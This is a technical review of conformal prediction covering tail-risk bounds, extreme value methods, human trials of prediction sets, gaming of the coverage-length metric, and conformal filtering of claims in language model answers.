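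For losses between 0 and 1, the p-value of a setting with no loss on any calibration case is (1 − α)ⁿ. At δ = 5%, such a setting can pass only if α is at least about 3/n, the same bound as for n trials without a failure. To get a guarantee about its own calibration set, the boatyard would need about 30,000 days of records, three times as many as for conformal risk control.

For unbounded losses, the method relies on p-values that become valid only as the sample grows, so they are least reliable for rare catastrophes. A sample of 1,000 days has a 90% chance of containing no event that occurs once in 10,000 days. In that case, the sample's average loss and estimated uncertainty do not reflect such events.

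### Bounds on the worst losses

Tail measures describe the worst losses separately from the rest. Value-at-risk at 95% is the loss that 95% of cases do not exceed. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Suppose there is no damage on 95 of 100 days, $10,000 of damage on each of four days, and $1 million on one day. The average is $10,400 and the value-at-risk is zero, but the CVaR is $208,000.

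Conformal prediction bounds a value-at-risk, since its threshold is a level that most errors do not exceed. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* that such measures often understate the risk because they ignore how large the losses beyond that level are.

*Quantile Risk Control* (2022) introduced distribution-free bounds on CVaR, the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases. It uses the calibration losses to build a cautious estimate of the whole loss distribution. In a simple version with 200 cases and 90% confidence, the method replaces each quantile with the one 8.7 percentage points higher. No observed losses remain for the top 8.7%, so it uses the largest possible loss there. That top 8.7% makes up 43% of the tail when the user bounds the average of the worst 20%. For the worst 5%, the whole tail is set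 to the largest possible loss, so the bound is too.

Chen and colleagues estimate the CVaR directly and add a margin based on the normal distribution. They tested this on 10,000 prompts to a language model, using the toxicity of its answers as the loss. Their method kept the CVaR near or below its limit and needed fewer attempts per answer than the more conservative bounds. Their theorem assumes that losses are bounded and holds only as the sample grows to infinity, although they claim a finite-sample guarantee in their introduction.

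The difference matters with small samples. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, calibrated on 200 cases and required the average of the worst 20% of losses to stay within its limit in 90% of trials. Chen and colleagues' method succeeded in only about 84% of trials on each of three data sets. The older bounds succeeded every time but were very cautious. For photos showing several objects, the better one produced sets averaging 6.8 labels. Shi and colleagues' own method averaged 3.3 labels and succeeded in 96% of trials.

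Their method extends the rank argument to many new cases at once. The n calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins. If the losses are independent draws from one distribution without ties, every way of allocating the new cases to these bins is equally likely. The method simulates many allocations, sets each new loss to the upper end of its bin, and takes a high quantile of the resulting risks. The top bin has no observed upper end, so the method uses the largest possible loss there.

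Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, bound the CVaR itself instead of giving a bound that holds with high probability, which *Conformal Risk Control* had left as an open problem. They transform each loss so that its expected value is at least the CVaR, and then apply conformal risk control. For non-negative losses, their formula requires at least

n ≥ B / ((1 − β) × α) − 1

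calibration cases, where 1 − β is the share of worst cases and α is now the limit on their average loss. To keep the average of the worst 1% of days below $10,000, the boatyard again needs 9,999 days. This is no coincidence, because an average of $100 over all days already implies that limit.

*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) offers a method for settings where the true answer arrives after each prediction. The method adjusts to past losses and keeps the CVaR of the whole sequence near its target in the long run, even for adversarial data, but it does not limit the damage from the first catastrophic error.

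### Extrapolating beyond the largest score

*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) uses extreme value theory to replace the infinite intervals that arise when α is below 1/(n + 1) with finite ones. Hydrologists use the same branch of statistics to estimate the size of a thousand-year flood from a century of records.

The method selects a high level u, such as the one that 5% of calibration scores exceed. It then fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the scores above u:

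P(S > y, given S > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. If ξ is negative, scores have an upper limit. If ξ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially. If ξ is positive, it falls off more slowly, so very large scores are more common. The fitted curve gives an estimate of any high quantile, including those beyond the largest observed score.

Because this estimate can be too low, Pasche and colleagues use the upper end of a confidence interval for the quantile as their threshold. For α = 0.01%, they can choose the quantile that scores exceed with probability 0.005%, and a confidence interval that misses it with probability 0.005%. If the interval is valid, the two error probabilities add up to at most 0.01%, so coverage reaches its target.

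The result depends heavily on ξ. For α = 0.001%, the estimated quantile lies 8.5σ above u if ξ is 0 and 29.6σ above it if ξ is 0.25. With 1,000 calibration scores, only 50 lie above u, and these are often too few to distinguish the two values of ξ, since the standard error of the estimate is about 0.15 by the usual formula. The confidence interval accounts for this uncertainty, but not for the possibility that the curve has the wrong form.

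Pasche and colleagues simulated calibration sets of 1,000 to 10,000 cases and miscoverage levels from 0.1% down to 0.001%. The simple estimate without a confidence interval often gave too little coverage. Their preferred version reached the target on average in all but one setting, where it fell slightly short, but it was often more conservative than necessary. In the most extreme case, with 1,000 calibration cases and a miscoverage level of 0.001%, computing the confidence interval caused numerical problems in up to 85% of runs. The simulated errors followed normal and t-distributions, which satisfy the theory's assumption about tails, so the simulations did not test cases where that assumption fails.

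They also forecast the daily flow of the river Aare in Bern one day ahead. They calibrated on ten years of data and tested on the next 38, giving more weight to days from the same season. At the two highest coverage levels, the ordinary intervals were infinite. The new intervals were finite and met the target at every level up to 99.99% with each forecasting model. In 1973, for example, the new interval included a flow that exceeded the best model's own 99.99% limit.

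At the 99.99% level, however, 38 years of data should contain only 1.4 misses, so the test gives little evidence about the true error rate. If misses are independent, a method that misses twice as often as permitted would still have a 23% chance of passing with at most one miss. Pasche and colleagues also excluded all data after 1999 because the river's flow had changed too much, and a city relying on the old calibration would have had no warning of that change.

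### The assumption about tails

In *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) explain that regions without data provide no information, so any guarantee there needs further assumptions. Extreme value theory assumes that as the threshold u rises, the distribution of the scores above it, suitably rescaled, approaches a generalized Pareto distribution. Most well-known distributions satisfy this assumption, so it is much weaker than a full model of the data, but the method is no longer distribution-free. Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that the method lacks the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction and consider this loss unavoidable.

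The property holds in the limit and does not determine how high u must be. In practice, the user assumes that whatever causes moderately large errors also causes the extreme ones. Suppose rain causes nearly all high water on a river, but a dam upstream fails on one day in 10,000. Ten years of daily records have a 69% chance of containing no dam failure. A curve fitted to those records describes only floods caused by rain, and its confidence interval does not account for the larger danger of a dam failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which extrapolates from small tests to deployment scale, also depends on whether the tests capture the tail's behaviour.

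### A shortage that all methods share

Every statistical method that uses only the sample lacks data on rare events, which is one defense of conformal prediction. Software engineers reached the same conclusion decades ago. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered testing, reliability models, redundancy and good engineering practice as evidence that a system almost never fails. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, they recalled that each kind of evidence reached its limits as the requirements became stricter. Conformal prediction at least makes the shortage of data visible by returning an infinite interval, whereas a model with a wrongly assumed tail returns a finite one that may be far too narrow.

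The defence is weaker against methods that draw on other knowledge. Engelke and colleagues cite evidence that weather models learned from data predict record-breaking events less well than physical models, whose laws also apply outside the observed range. A proof can cover inputs that no test has reached, and an engineer can build a barrier that limits the damage when a forecast fails. The barrier also lowers B, so conformal risk control needs less data.

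Having records of only a handful of patients with dangerous falls in blood pressure does not justify using a 95% guarantee as evidence of safety. The clinic still has to examine those patients separately to find out whether its prediction sets include the falls.

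## Do prediction sets lead to better decisions?

A doctor who sees a set of three possible diagnoses still has to choose one treatment. The set can have exactly the guaranteed coverage without improving that choice.

Recht also doubts that coverage matters much for decisions. According to Hullman's summary, Recht argues that people can often correct a wrong action. If a cream doesn't help a rash, for example, the doctor can prescribe a different one two weeks later. In such cases, what matters is "whether you can do something when your predictions are wrong", and single predictions followed by corrections lead to nearly optimal decisions. He also thinks that researchers fixate on the guarantee and neglect how useful the sets are, since their theorems concern coverage and not width.

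Hullman is not convinced that the chance to correct mistakes makes sets unnecessary. A doctor who sees only the model's top diagnosis may fixate on it, and a set may include a condition that a hurried doctor would have overlooked. The extra labels could also distract the doctor. Hullman argues that the value of a set depends on the decision and on what the doctor would see instead, so researchers have to test sets against other displays. Hullman is closer to Recht on the guarantee itself. *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?* calls it unintuitive that conformal prediction places no formal requirements on the score, which largely determines how useful the sets are.

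Commenters on Hullman's post questioned how often people can correct their mistakes. One pointed out that after a wrong diagnosis, the remaining treatments are usually worse than those available at the start. The statistician Andrew Gelman distinguished between small, repeated decisions, where expected values are often enough, and a single large decision with little chance to adapt. He gave the example of a forecast that a candidate will receive 49% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The candidate would lose if the point prediction were exactly right, but has about a 37% chance of winning if the errors are normally distributed.

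Recht's argument is convincing for the rash but not for irreversible surgery. Many medical decisions fall between these two cases, and for them the value of a prediction set depends on how harmful it is to correct a mistake late.

### A trial against sets of fixed size

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with 450 paid participants. Each person did one of three tasks with no help, the model's three most likely labels, or a conformal prediction set, which gave nine groups of 50. The researchers chose α so that the conformal sets had about the same coverage as the three-label sets. Participants were shown this coverage and could choose a label outside the set.

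The table gives the advantage of conformal sets as Cohen's d, the difference in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation among participants.

| Task | Labels per conformal set | Advantage over no help | Advantage over three labels | Accuracy of the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photos shown for 0.22 seconds | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83.3% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67.2% |
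| Types of names in Wikipedia sentences | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1% |

All these advantages were statistically significant. In the emotion task, participants were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster. The researchers departed from their registered plan by replacing one data set, which contained too many non-English texts, and by using a different significance test.

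Conformal sets are smaller on average than the sets of three, and their size indicates how uncertain the model is. A follow-up experiment with 50 new people suggests that size matters a great deal. It used the same emotion model and target coverage but a less efficient score, so the sets averaged 2.77 labels. Accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly because fewer sets had a single label, which is where people do best.

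The trial is good evidence for sets of varying size but weaker evidence for conformal calibration, because listing every label that scores above an uncalibrated cutoff also produces sets of varying size, and no group received such lists. No group saw only the model's top answer, either. In the emotion and name tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help, so participants would have done better by always accepting its top answer. In the photo task, people were more accurate than the model overall, but for objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, participants with conformal sets tended to do worse than those without help.

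### Familiar and distorted images

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas, Hullman and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 600 people to see no predictions, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set with a target coverage of 95%. The top answer and the top ten came with the model's confidence, but the conformal sets did not. Each participant labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 classes. Four of the images were ordinary photos, and the other twelve had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which made them unlike the calibration data.

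The researchers classed an image as hard if the model gave its true label a low probability. The table shows estimated accuracy for four kinds of image.

| Images | Labels per conformal set | With top answer | With top ten | With conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
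| Distorted, hard, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On easy distorted images, where the top answer was always right, the sets only added wrong labels. They helped most on hard images. However, accuracy with sets was only 52.8% on hard ordinary photos whose sets averaged about 51 labels. Without help, people labelled 23.6% of the images in the third row correctly and 52.2% of those in the last. Conformal sets were therefore no better than no help for the last group, and the other two displays lowered accuracy.

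The sets' advantage on hard distorted images probably came from their coverage. They contained the true label for 90% of the images in each of the last two rows, while the top ten contained it for 60% and 20%. In a follow-up post, Hullman says this limits the study, because the researchers wanted to know what happens when the stated guarantee is false and the distortions hardly broke it. Coverage stayed above 80% across the collection of distorted images, and the researchers would have had to pick images selectively to lower it much further. The results therefore apply to changes that conformal sets can withstand, and Hullman doubts that users could tell in advance whether they face such a change.

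Over all 16 images, accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with conformal sets. The small lead for conformal sets depends on the mix of images, three quarters of which were distorted. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct label, and at the end they said what they would pay to use the same display in another round. Those with conformal sets offered $1.78 on average, although the sets had raised average earnings by only about $0.98. The other groups overvalued their displays by similar amounts.

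A set that contains the true label helps only if the person picks that label. On hard ordinary photos, 60% of the wrong answers from people with conformal sets came when the set contained the correct label. One remedy is to allow only answers from the set. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez that suggests this restriction makes people more accurate when the model is well calibrated. The restriction leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from, but the person's accuracy can't exceed the coverage of the sets. A larger α makes the sets smaller and lowers this limit. Cresswell and colleagues describe related work in which Straitouri and others search for the α that makes the expert most accurate, instead of fixing it at 5% or 10%.

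### Sets with only one answer

In Cresswell and colleagues' emotion task, participants saw the words "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the set. The 92% figure was about right on average over all comments. But a participant who saw only "gratitude" in the set would naturally conclude that this answer had a 92% chance of being right, which the guarantee does not imply.

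Suppose a hospital has a model that classifies photos of moles as benign or malignant. The hospital calibrates it on 1,000 photos with a target coverage of 90%, and each label's score is 1 minus its estimated probability.

- For 500 clear photos, the model gives one label a probability of 95%. That label is right for 410 photos and wrong for 90.
- For 500 unclear photos, the model gives one label a probability of 60%. That label is right for 300 photos and wrong for 200.

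The true labels therefore have 410 scores of 0.05, 300 of 0.40, 200 of 0.60 and 90 of 0.95. The threshold is the 901st smallest score, which is 0.60. A clear photo gets only its more likely label, because the other label's score of 0.95 is above the threshold. An unclear photo gets both labels.

If new photos follow the same pattern, sets with two labels are always right, and sets with one label are right 82% of the time. Overall coverage is 91%, as guaranteed, but a doctor who trusts single labels to be right 90% of the time will see almost twice as many errors among them as expected.

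For any question with two possible answers, if a share s of the sets contain one answer and the rest contain both, then

accuracy of single answers = 1 − (overall miscoverage rate)/s.

With two possible answers and 90% coverage, single answers are right 80% of the time if they make up half of the sets, and 60% of the time if they make up a quarter, because sets with both answers can't miss. Giving both answers more often therefore doesn't make the remaining single answers more reliable unless misses also become rarer. With more than two possible answers, larger sets can miss too, so single answers may have higher coverage than the sets overall. For the ordinary photos in Zhang and colleagues' study, sets with at most one label had 96.1% coverage, slightly above the 95% target. Users can estimate how reliable single answers are by counting how often they are right on new labelled cases.

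Hullman's *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* collects other misreadings from medical papers. A commentary in *Nature Medicine* credits the method with "personalized" measures of uncertainty. The sets use each patient's data, but that does not guarantee the stated coverage for each patient. Other papers treat the nonconformity score as a measure of how unusual a patient is, but the score rates candidate answers, and a model can make a confident prediction for a patient unlike any in its training data. Some papers suggest that newer methods protect against changes in the data without further assumptions, but even Gibbs and colleagues' method requires the user to choose which changes to allow for.

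Hullman also criticises sceptics who reject conformal prediction because its simplest version guarantees coverage only on average over all patients. These sceptics overlook methods that guarantee coverage for groups and classes.

### When a set is the right summary

Decision theory can identify the kind of user for whom a prediction set contains the right information. Kiyani and colleagues (2025) consider a risk-averse person who wants a guarantee about the result of an action. Let u(a, y) be the utility of action a when the outcome is y. For each case x, the person chooses an action a(x) and a promised utility v(x), subject to

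P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ v(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The aim is to maximize the average promise. This is equivalent to choosing a prediction set with coverage 1 − α and then taking the action with the best worst-case result over the set.

To see why, start with any action and promise that satisfy the condition. Collect all outcomes for which the promise holds:

C(x) = {y : u(a(x), y) ≥ v(x)}.

This set contains the true outcome exactly when the promise is kept, so its coverage is at least 1 − α. The worst result of a(x) over the set is at least v(x), and the cautious rule picks an action whose worst result is at least as good. Conversely, anyone with a valid set can follow the cautious rule and promise the chosen action's worst result over the set, a promise that holds whenever the set contains the outcome. Someone who wants such a promise therefore loses nothing by using the right prediction set.

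The right set depends on the decision. Suppose the boatyard's forecast is a water level of 2.00 metres, with normal errors and a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. The usual 90% interval runs from 1.67 to 2.33 metres, so the cautious owner builds a barrier of 2.33 metres. But low water does no damage, so the owner doesn't need a lower limit. A set that includes every level up to 2.26 metres also has 90% coverage and requires a lower barrier.

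The promise has the same weakness as marginal coverage: it only has to hold on average. If storms come on one day in ten, the owner could leave the barrier down on those days, promise that nothing will happen, and protect the yard fully on all other days. The promise would still hold 90% of the time. To rule this out, the owner needs a separate guarantee for stormy days.

Someone who wants the best average result needs probabilities as well. One commenter on Hullman's follow-up post gives the example of a chatbot that assesses symptoms. The patient should go to hospital even if heartburn is more likely than a heart attack. Suppose a hospital visit counts as a loss of 1 and an untreated heart attack as a loss of 100. If the probability of a heart attack is 5%, the average loss is 5 for staying at home and 1 for going to hospital. A classifier that includes only labels with an estimated probability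 of at least 15% would return {heartburn}, and a patient following the cautious rule would stay at home.

A smaller α might add "heart attack" to the set, but the patient would see the same set whether the probability of a heart attack was 0.5% or 60%. At 0.5%, staying at home has the lower average loss. The classifier's probabilities would distinguish these cases if they were accurate, but neural networks' probabilities often aren't. Recalibrating them helps, though a recalibrated 5% is still an average over all patients who receive that estimate.

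Real users may follow neither rule. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, about 39% of the people given conformal sets said they looked at the suggestions first and then judged them, while about 23% said they formed their own idea first and then checked whether it was in the set. The same set can affect these two groups differently, so a proof about an ideal decision maker cannot replace a trial.

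### Shorter intervals that are worse

Researchers usually compare conformal methods by coverage and average interval length, and prefer shorter intervals when coverage is equal. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a method can score better on these measures by giving some people useless intervals.

In their example, 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient to expect recovery within zero to four years, which gives 60% coverage. Bob tells 75% of his patients, chosen at random, to expect recovery within zero to five years, and falsely tells the rest that they will recover immediately. His coverage is also 60%, since 0.75 × 80% = 60%, but his intervals average only 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 years, compared with Alice's four.

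The general version works with any conformal method. It returns an empty set, or a single point for numerical outcomes, with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it runs the method with a smaller miscoverage level,

α′ = 1 − (1 − α)/p.

Total coverage is p × (1 − α′) = 1 − α, as before. With α = 10% and p = 96%, the method returns an uninformative result 4% of the time and uses α′ = 6.25% the rest of the time. Barber and colleagues used the same technique in their work on subgroups, but Min and colleagues examine how it affects average length.

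The trick shortens the average interval length if the wider interval has less length per percentage point of coverage. Bob's five-year interval takes 0.0625 years per point, compared with 0.067 for Alice's. The trick can't help when the intervals come from absolute residuals and smaller errors are always more common than larger ones, because each extra point of coverage then takes at least as much length as the one before. It can help when the model is wrong in a way that makes small errors rare. Min and colleagues simulated outcomes in two clusters, one above and one below the model's prediction. An interval around the prediction covers few outcomes until it reaches both clusters, and then a little more length adds a lot of coverage. At an 80% target, the trick reduced the average length from 21.89 to 21.26, while coverage was 79.2% without it and 79.9% with it.

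Checking coverage within groups would not expose the trick, because the empty sets are equally likely for everyone. Min and colleagues therefore propose measuring interval stability, or how much the interval for the same input varies across repeated runs. This detects Bob's coin toss, but it would miss a version that used the last digits of a patient's record number instead, since each patient would then get the same interval every time.

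An ordinary method can also score well on average length while leaving difficult cases uncovered. In the earlier clinic example, where 80% of patients were under 65, the single threshold extends the intervals by 10 mmHg on either side, while separate thresholds for the two age groups extend them by an average of 10.8 mmHg. Both have 90% coverage, so the single threshold looks better in the usual comparison, even though its intervals miss the outcome for half of the older patients.

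## How is conformal prediction applied to language model output?

To build a prediction set, a user compares the score of every possible answer with a threshold. This is quick for a thousand image classes, and for house prices a formula gives the range of prices that pass. But a language model answers in free text, made up of tokens (words or fragments of words). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. That is too many to score, and a prediction set containing even a tiny fraction of them would be too large to read.

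Many of these texts also mean the same thing. A model asked where Abraham Lincoln was born may answer "Kentucky", "in Hodgenville, Kentucky" or "on a farm near Hodgenville", and all three are right. The model spreads its probability over such wordings, so the reference answer can have a low probability even when the correct answers together have a high one.

Prediction sets for single tokens avoid the first problem, but Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, point out that token coverage does not ensure that a whole text is correct. If misses were independent, 20 sets with 90% coverage each would all contain the right token only 12% of the time. Other methods restrict the possible answers or provide a guarantee about a different event.

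### Multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice question is an ordinary classification problem, and Kumar and colleagues applied conformal prediction to such questions in 2023. As with images, the score of an option can be 1 minus the model's probability for it. The method guarantees a minimum probability that the prediction set contains the correct option.

The probabilities can also come from asking the model the same question many times. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, drew 50 responses to each question of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question. Their score combines how often an option appears with how much seeing the question reduces the model's uncertainty about the response at each layer of the model. They tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. At target error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the sets missed the correct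 option 8.7%, 16.9% and 23.7% of the time. The size of the gap at the 30% target suggests that many questions had equal scores, which can happen when all 50 responses agree.

### Sampled answers

For open questions, the model can supply the candidate answers. Quach and colleagues proposed in 2023 to draw several answers from the model and build a calibrated set from them. The set is guaranteed, with a chosen probability, to contain at least one acceptable answer. The others may be false, and the user still has to find the acceptable one.

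Suppose each sampled answer has a confidence between 0 and 1. In Wang and colleagues' version, the nonconformity score of a calibration question is 1 minus the highest confidence among its acceptable sampled answers, or infinity if there are none. The threshold q is the k-th smallest score, as usual. The set for a new question contains every sampled answer with confidence of at least 1 − q.

The infinite scores create a limit that ordinary conformal prediction doesn't have. Normally an infinite threshold returns every possible answer, which is useless but always includes the right one. Here it returns only the sampled answers, and if they are all wrong, no threshold helps. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, call the lowest attainable error rate the minimum risk level. If m of n calibration questions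 have no acceptable sample, a finite threshold exists only if

α ≥ (m + 1)/(n + 1).

With n = 500 calibration questions, of which m = 60 have no acceptable sample, the lowest error rate that can be guaranteed is 61/501, or 12.2%. A user who asks for a 10% error rate gets every sampled answer, but coverage is still only about 88%. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both give the limit as m/(n + 1), which is slightly lower than their own threshold rules require.

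Dropping the 60 questions with no acceptable sample from the calibration set would produce a threshold that gives 90% coverage only among questions that have one. These make up 88% of new questions, so overall coverage would be about 79%. Wang and colleagues therefore keep such questions in the calibration set.

Li and colleagues tested the limit on six question collections with five open models, drawing 20 answers per question. Coverage usually fell short of the target below the limit, but stayed close to the target or exceeded it above the limit. Drawing more answers lowered the limit, but by less with each additional answer.

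The limit also depends on what counts as acceptable. In these tests, an answer was acceptable if another model rated its similarity to the reference answer at 0.7 or higher. A stricter cutoff raises the limit, but a looser one may accept an answer that differs from the reference only in a date. Li and colleagues note that a user who wants a single answer can take the most confident one in the set, but the guarantee does not apply to that choice.

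### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto's method, conformal factuality, returns one text instead of a set of texts. It deletes doubtful claims from the model's answer until the rest is likely to be true. The guarantee covers the probability that all the remaining claims are true.

The filtered text still corresponds to a prediction set, which consists of all statements that imply it. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" corresponds to a set that includes "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky" and many false statements about other places in the state. The text is correct exactly when this set contains the full truth. Deleting claims makes the text vaguer and the set larger, without anyone having to list its members.

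1. Let the model answer n calibration questions, and split each answer into separate claims.
2. Give each claim a confidence score.
3. Check each claim against a reference.
4. Find the safe threshold of each answer, which is the score of its most confident false claim, or zero if it has none. Keeping only claims that score above this threshold leaves no false ones.
5. Sort the n safe thresholds and take the k-th smallest as q, where k is again (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
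6. In a new answer, delete every claim with a score of q or less, and join the rest into a text.

Suppose one calibration answer is a short biography of a composer with five claims.

| Claim | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She was a composer | 0.98 | yes |
| She was born in Norway | 0.90 | yes |
| She was born in 1871 | 0.62 | no |
| She studied in Leipzig | 0.55 | yes |
| She won a national prize in 1910 | 0.20 | no |

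The false claim with the highest confidence is the year of birth, so the safe threshold is 0.62. With 19 calibration answers and a 90% target, q is the 18th smallest safe threshold. If q is 0.80 and the biography were a new answer, the filter would keep only the first two claims. It would delete both false claims, but also the true one about Leipzig. With an 80% target, q is the 16th smallest safe threshold. If that is 0.60, the wrong year of birth would stay in the text, and the whole answer would count as an error.

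The proof is the usual rank argument. A new answer's safe threshold is exchangeable with those of the calibration answers, and the filtered text is free of false claims whenever that threshold is at most q. Therefore

P(all remaining claims are true) ≥ 1 − α.

This probability is an average over calibration sets and questions. The usual upper bound also holds if no two safe thresholds are equal. In practice, however, all answers without a false claim have the same safe threshold, so if the model makes few errors, the filter may delete nothing and still exceed the target. An empty text counts as correct, so a filter that deletes everything also satisfies the guarantee. The amount of text left depends on how well the confidence scores separate true claims from false ones.

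Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to write the answers, split them into claims and join the remaining claims. Their best method of scoring a claim was to ask the model the same question five more times and count how many of the new answers contained the claim. They checked the claims in 50 answers per data set themselves, because they had found many errors in earlier work by paid annotators. They counted subjective claims as true.

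The share of answers without a false claim rose from 30% to 80% for biographies, from 78% to 93% for Natural Questions (real queries to Google) and from 75% to 95% for MATH, a collection of competition problems. For biographies, this meant deleting about half of the claims. The initial figures are for GPT-4, a 2023 model that newer models have since surpassed. The initial figure for biographies is low partly because one false claim is enough to exclude an answer from the share. If an answer made 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, all 20 would be true only 36% of the time.

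In one example, GPT-4 described Zamfir Ralli-Arbore as a Romanian activist and historian, a member of the National Liberal Party and an opponent of Soviet policies. The filtered version kept only his dates, nationality, region of origin and political activism.

Across 1,000 random splits of the 50 answers into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, average correctness was close to the target. Correctness varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, as expected with so few answers.

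### Guarantees by topic

A single threshold for all questions can work well for famous people and badly for obscure ones. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès found this in biographies written by GPT-3.5, measuring fame by visits to the person's Wikipedia page (*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, 2024). They replaced the single threshold with the quantile regression that Gibbs and colleagues had developed for overlapping groups. The guaranteed event stays the same, but it now has probability 1 − α within each topic or group of questions the user names. The filter then keeps more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

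In this test, an answer counted as correct if it contained at most three false claims. A stricter rule would have left little text, because the confidence scores were only weakly related to whether claims were true.

Cherian and colleagues also learn a better score. They combine four existing ones, including the frequency count and the model's own estimate of whether a claim is true, and choose the weights that keep the most claims. Changing the weights also changes the threshold, which makes the best weights harder to find. But the threshold is the solution of a linear program, so they can calculate how it responds to a small change in the weights and improve the weights step by step. They learn the weights on one part of the data and calibrate on another, which preserves the guarantee.

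On medical questions with a 90% target, the learned score raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%, so the filter still deleted most of them. A claim counted as true if GPT-3.5 classified it as supported by a reference answer, and another language model had written many of those answers.

A third change lets the confidence level vary by question. GPT-3.5 gave a several-sentence answer when asked how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee required deleting nearly all of that answer, but a 63% guarantee allowed almost all of it to be kept. The method learns which level will probably preserve at least 70% of the claims and reports that level with the answer. In the medical test, the reported levels ranged from 50% to 85%.

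These levels have to be calibrated. The guarantee is that within each named group and each band of reported levels, the share of answers without a false claim equals the average reported level. For example, among questions about medication with levels between 70% and 75%, between 70% and 75% of the answers contain no false claim. Similarly, it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. The user learns how doubtful an answer is, but an answer with a level of 63% still has a 37% chance of containing at least one false claim.

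### Thresholds that adapt to the prompt

Cherian and colleagues' guarantee requires a list of groups. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues avoid this requirement in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026). They train a small neural network to predict an answer's safe threshold from a numerical summary of the prompt. On separate calibration data, they divide each actual safe threshold by its prediction and take a quantile of these ratios. A new answer's threshold is this quantile times the network's prediction, so it differs from prompt to prompt.

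Coverage is still guaranteed only on average over all prompts, however well the network predicts. Experiments found more even coverage across topics, but the guarantee doesn't ensure it. The table shows the gap between actual coverage and an 80% target, in percentage points, averaged over eight categories such as cities, films and landmarks.

| Calibration | Needs the category? | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
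|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all | no | 3.60 | 6.45 |
| Prompt-adaptive | no | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Cherian and colleagues | yes | 1.63 | 2.12 |
| One threshold per category | yes | 0.33 | 0.50 |

For Gemma's texts about artworks, coverage rose from 65% with a single threshold to 81% with the adaptive method. Cherian and colleagues' method did worse than the adaptive one because its coverage was above the target. These figures are averages over 100 random splits. In a single split, the adaptive method's coverage of a category typically differed from its average by five or six percentage points, compared with three or four for the single threshold.

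The adaptive method made coverage more even but did not keep more text. Both it and the single threshold deleted between 82% and 85% of all claims, leaving about four or five per answer. They also deleted more than 80% of the correct claims, so they hardly distinguished true claims from false ones. The language models were fairly small, and the filter used the best of the six scores that Rubashevskii and colleagues compared.

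### Steps that depend on each other

Filtering claims one by one suits biographies, but in an argument it can remove a step that later steps depend on. In one example, GPT-4 had to find two unknown coordinates of points on a straight line. It calculated the slope in two ways and set the results equal to find the first coordinate, then made an arithmetic mistake in finding the second. The claim-by-claim filter removed the mistake but also one of the slope calculations, so the remaining text said "setting these equal" after giving only one slope.

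In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) use a stricter event, which requires every remaining step to follow from the problem, accepted facts and the earlier steps that remain. They ask GPT-4o to draw a graph showing which steps depend on which, and the filter keeps a step only if it also keeps everything that step depends on. For each calibration answer, they look for the first threshold at which the remaining steps no longer form a sound argument, then calibrate as before.

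The lower bound on coverage holds even if the graph is wrong, provided that someone checks directly whether the remaining steps are sound. Checking every combination of steps takes a lot of work, so Rubin-Toles and colleagues also calibrated with a shortcut that assumes the graph is correct. When they tested the result against direct human judgements on MATH problems, coverage stayed within the theoretical bounds.

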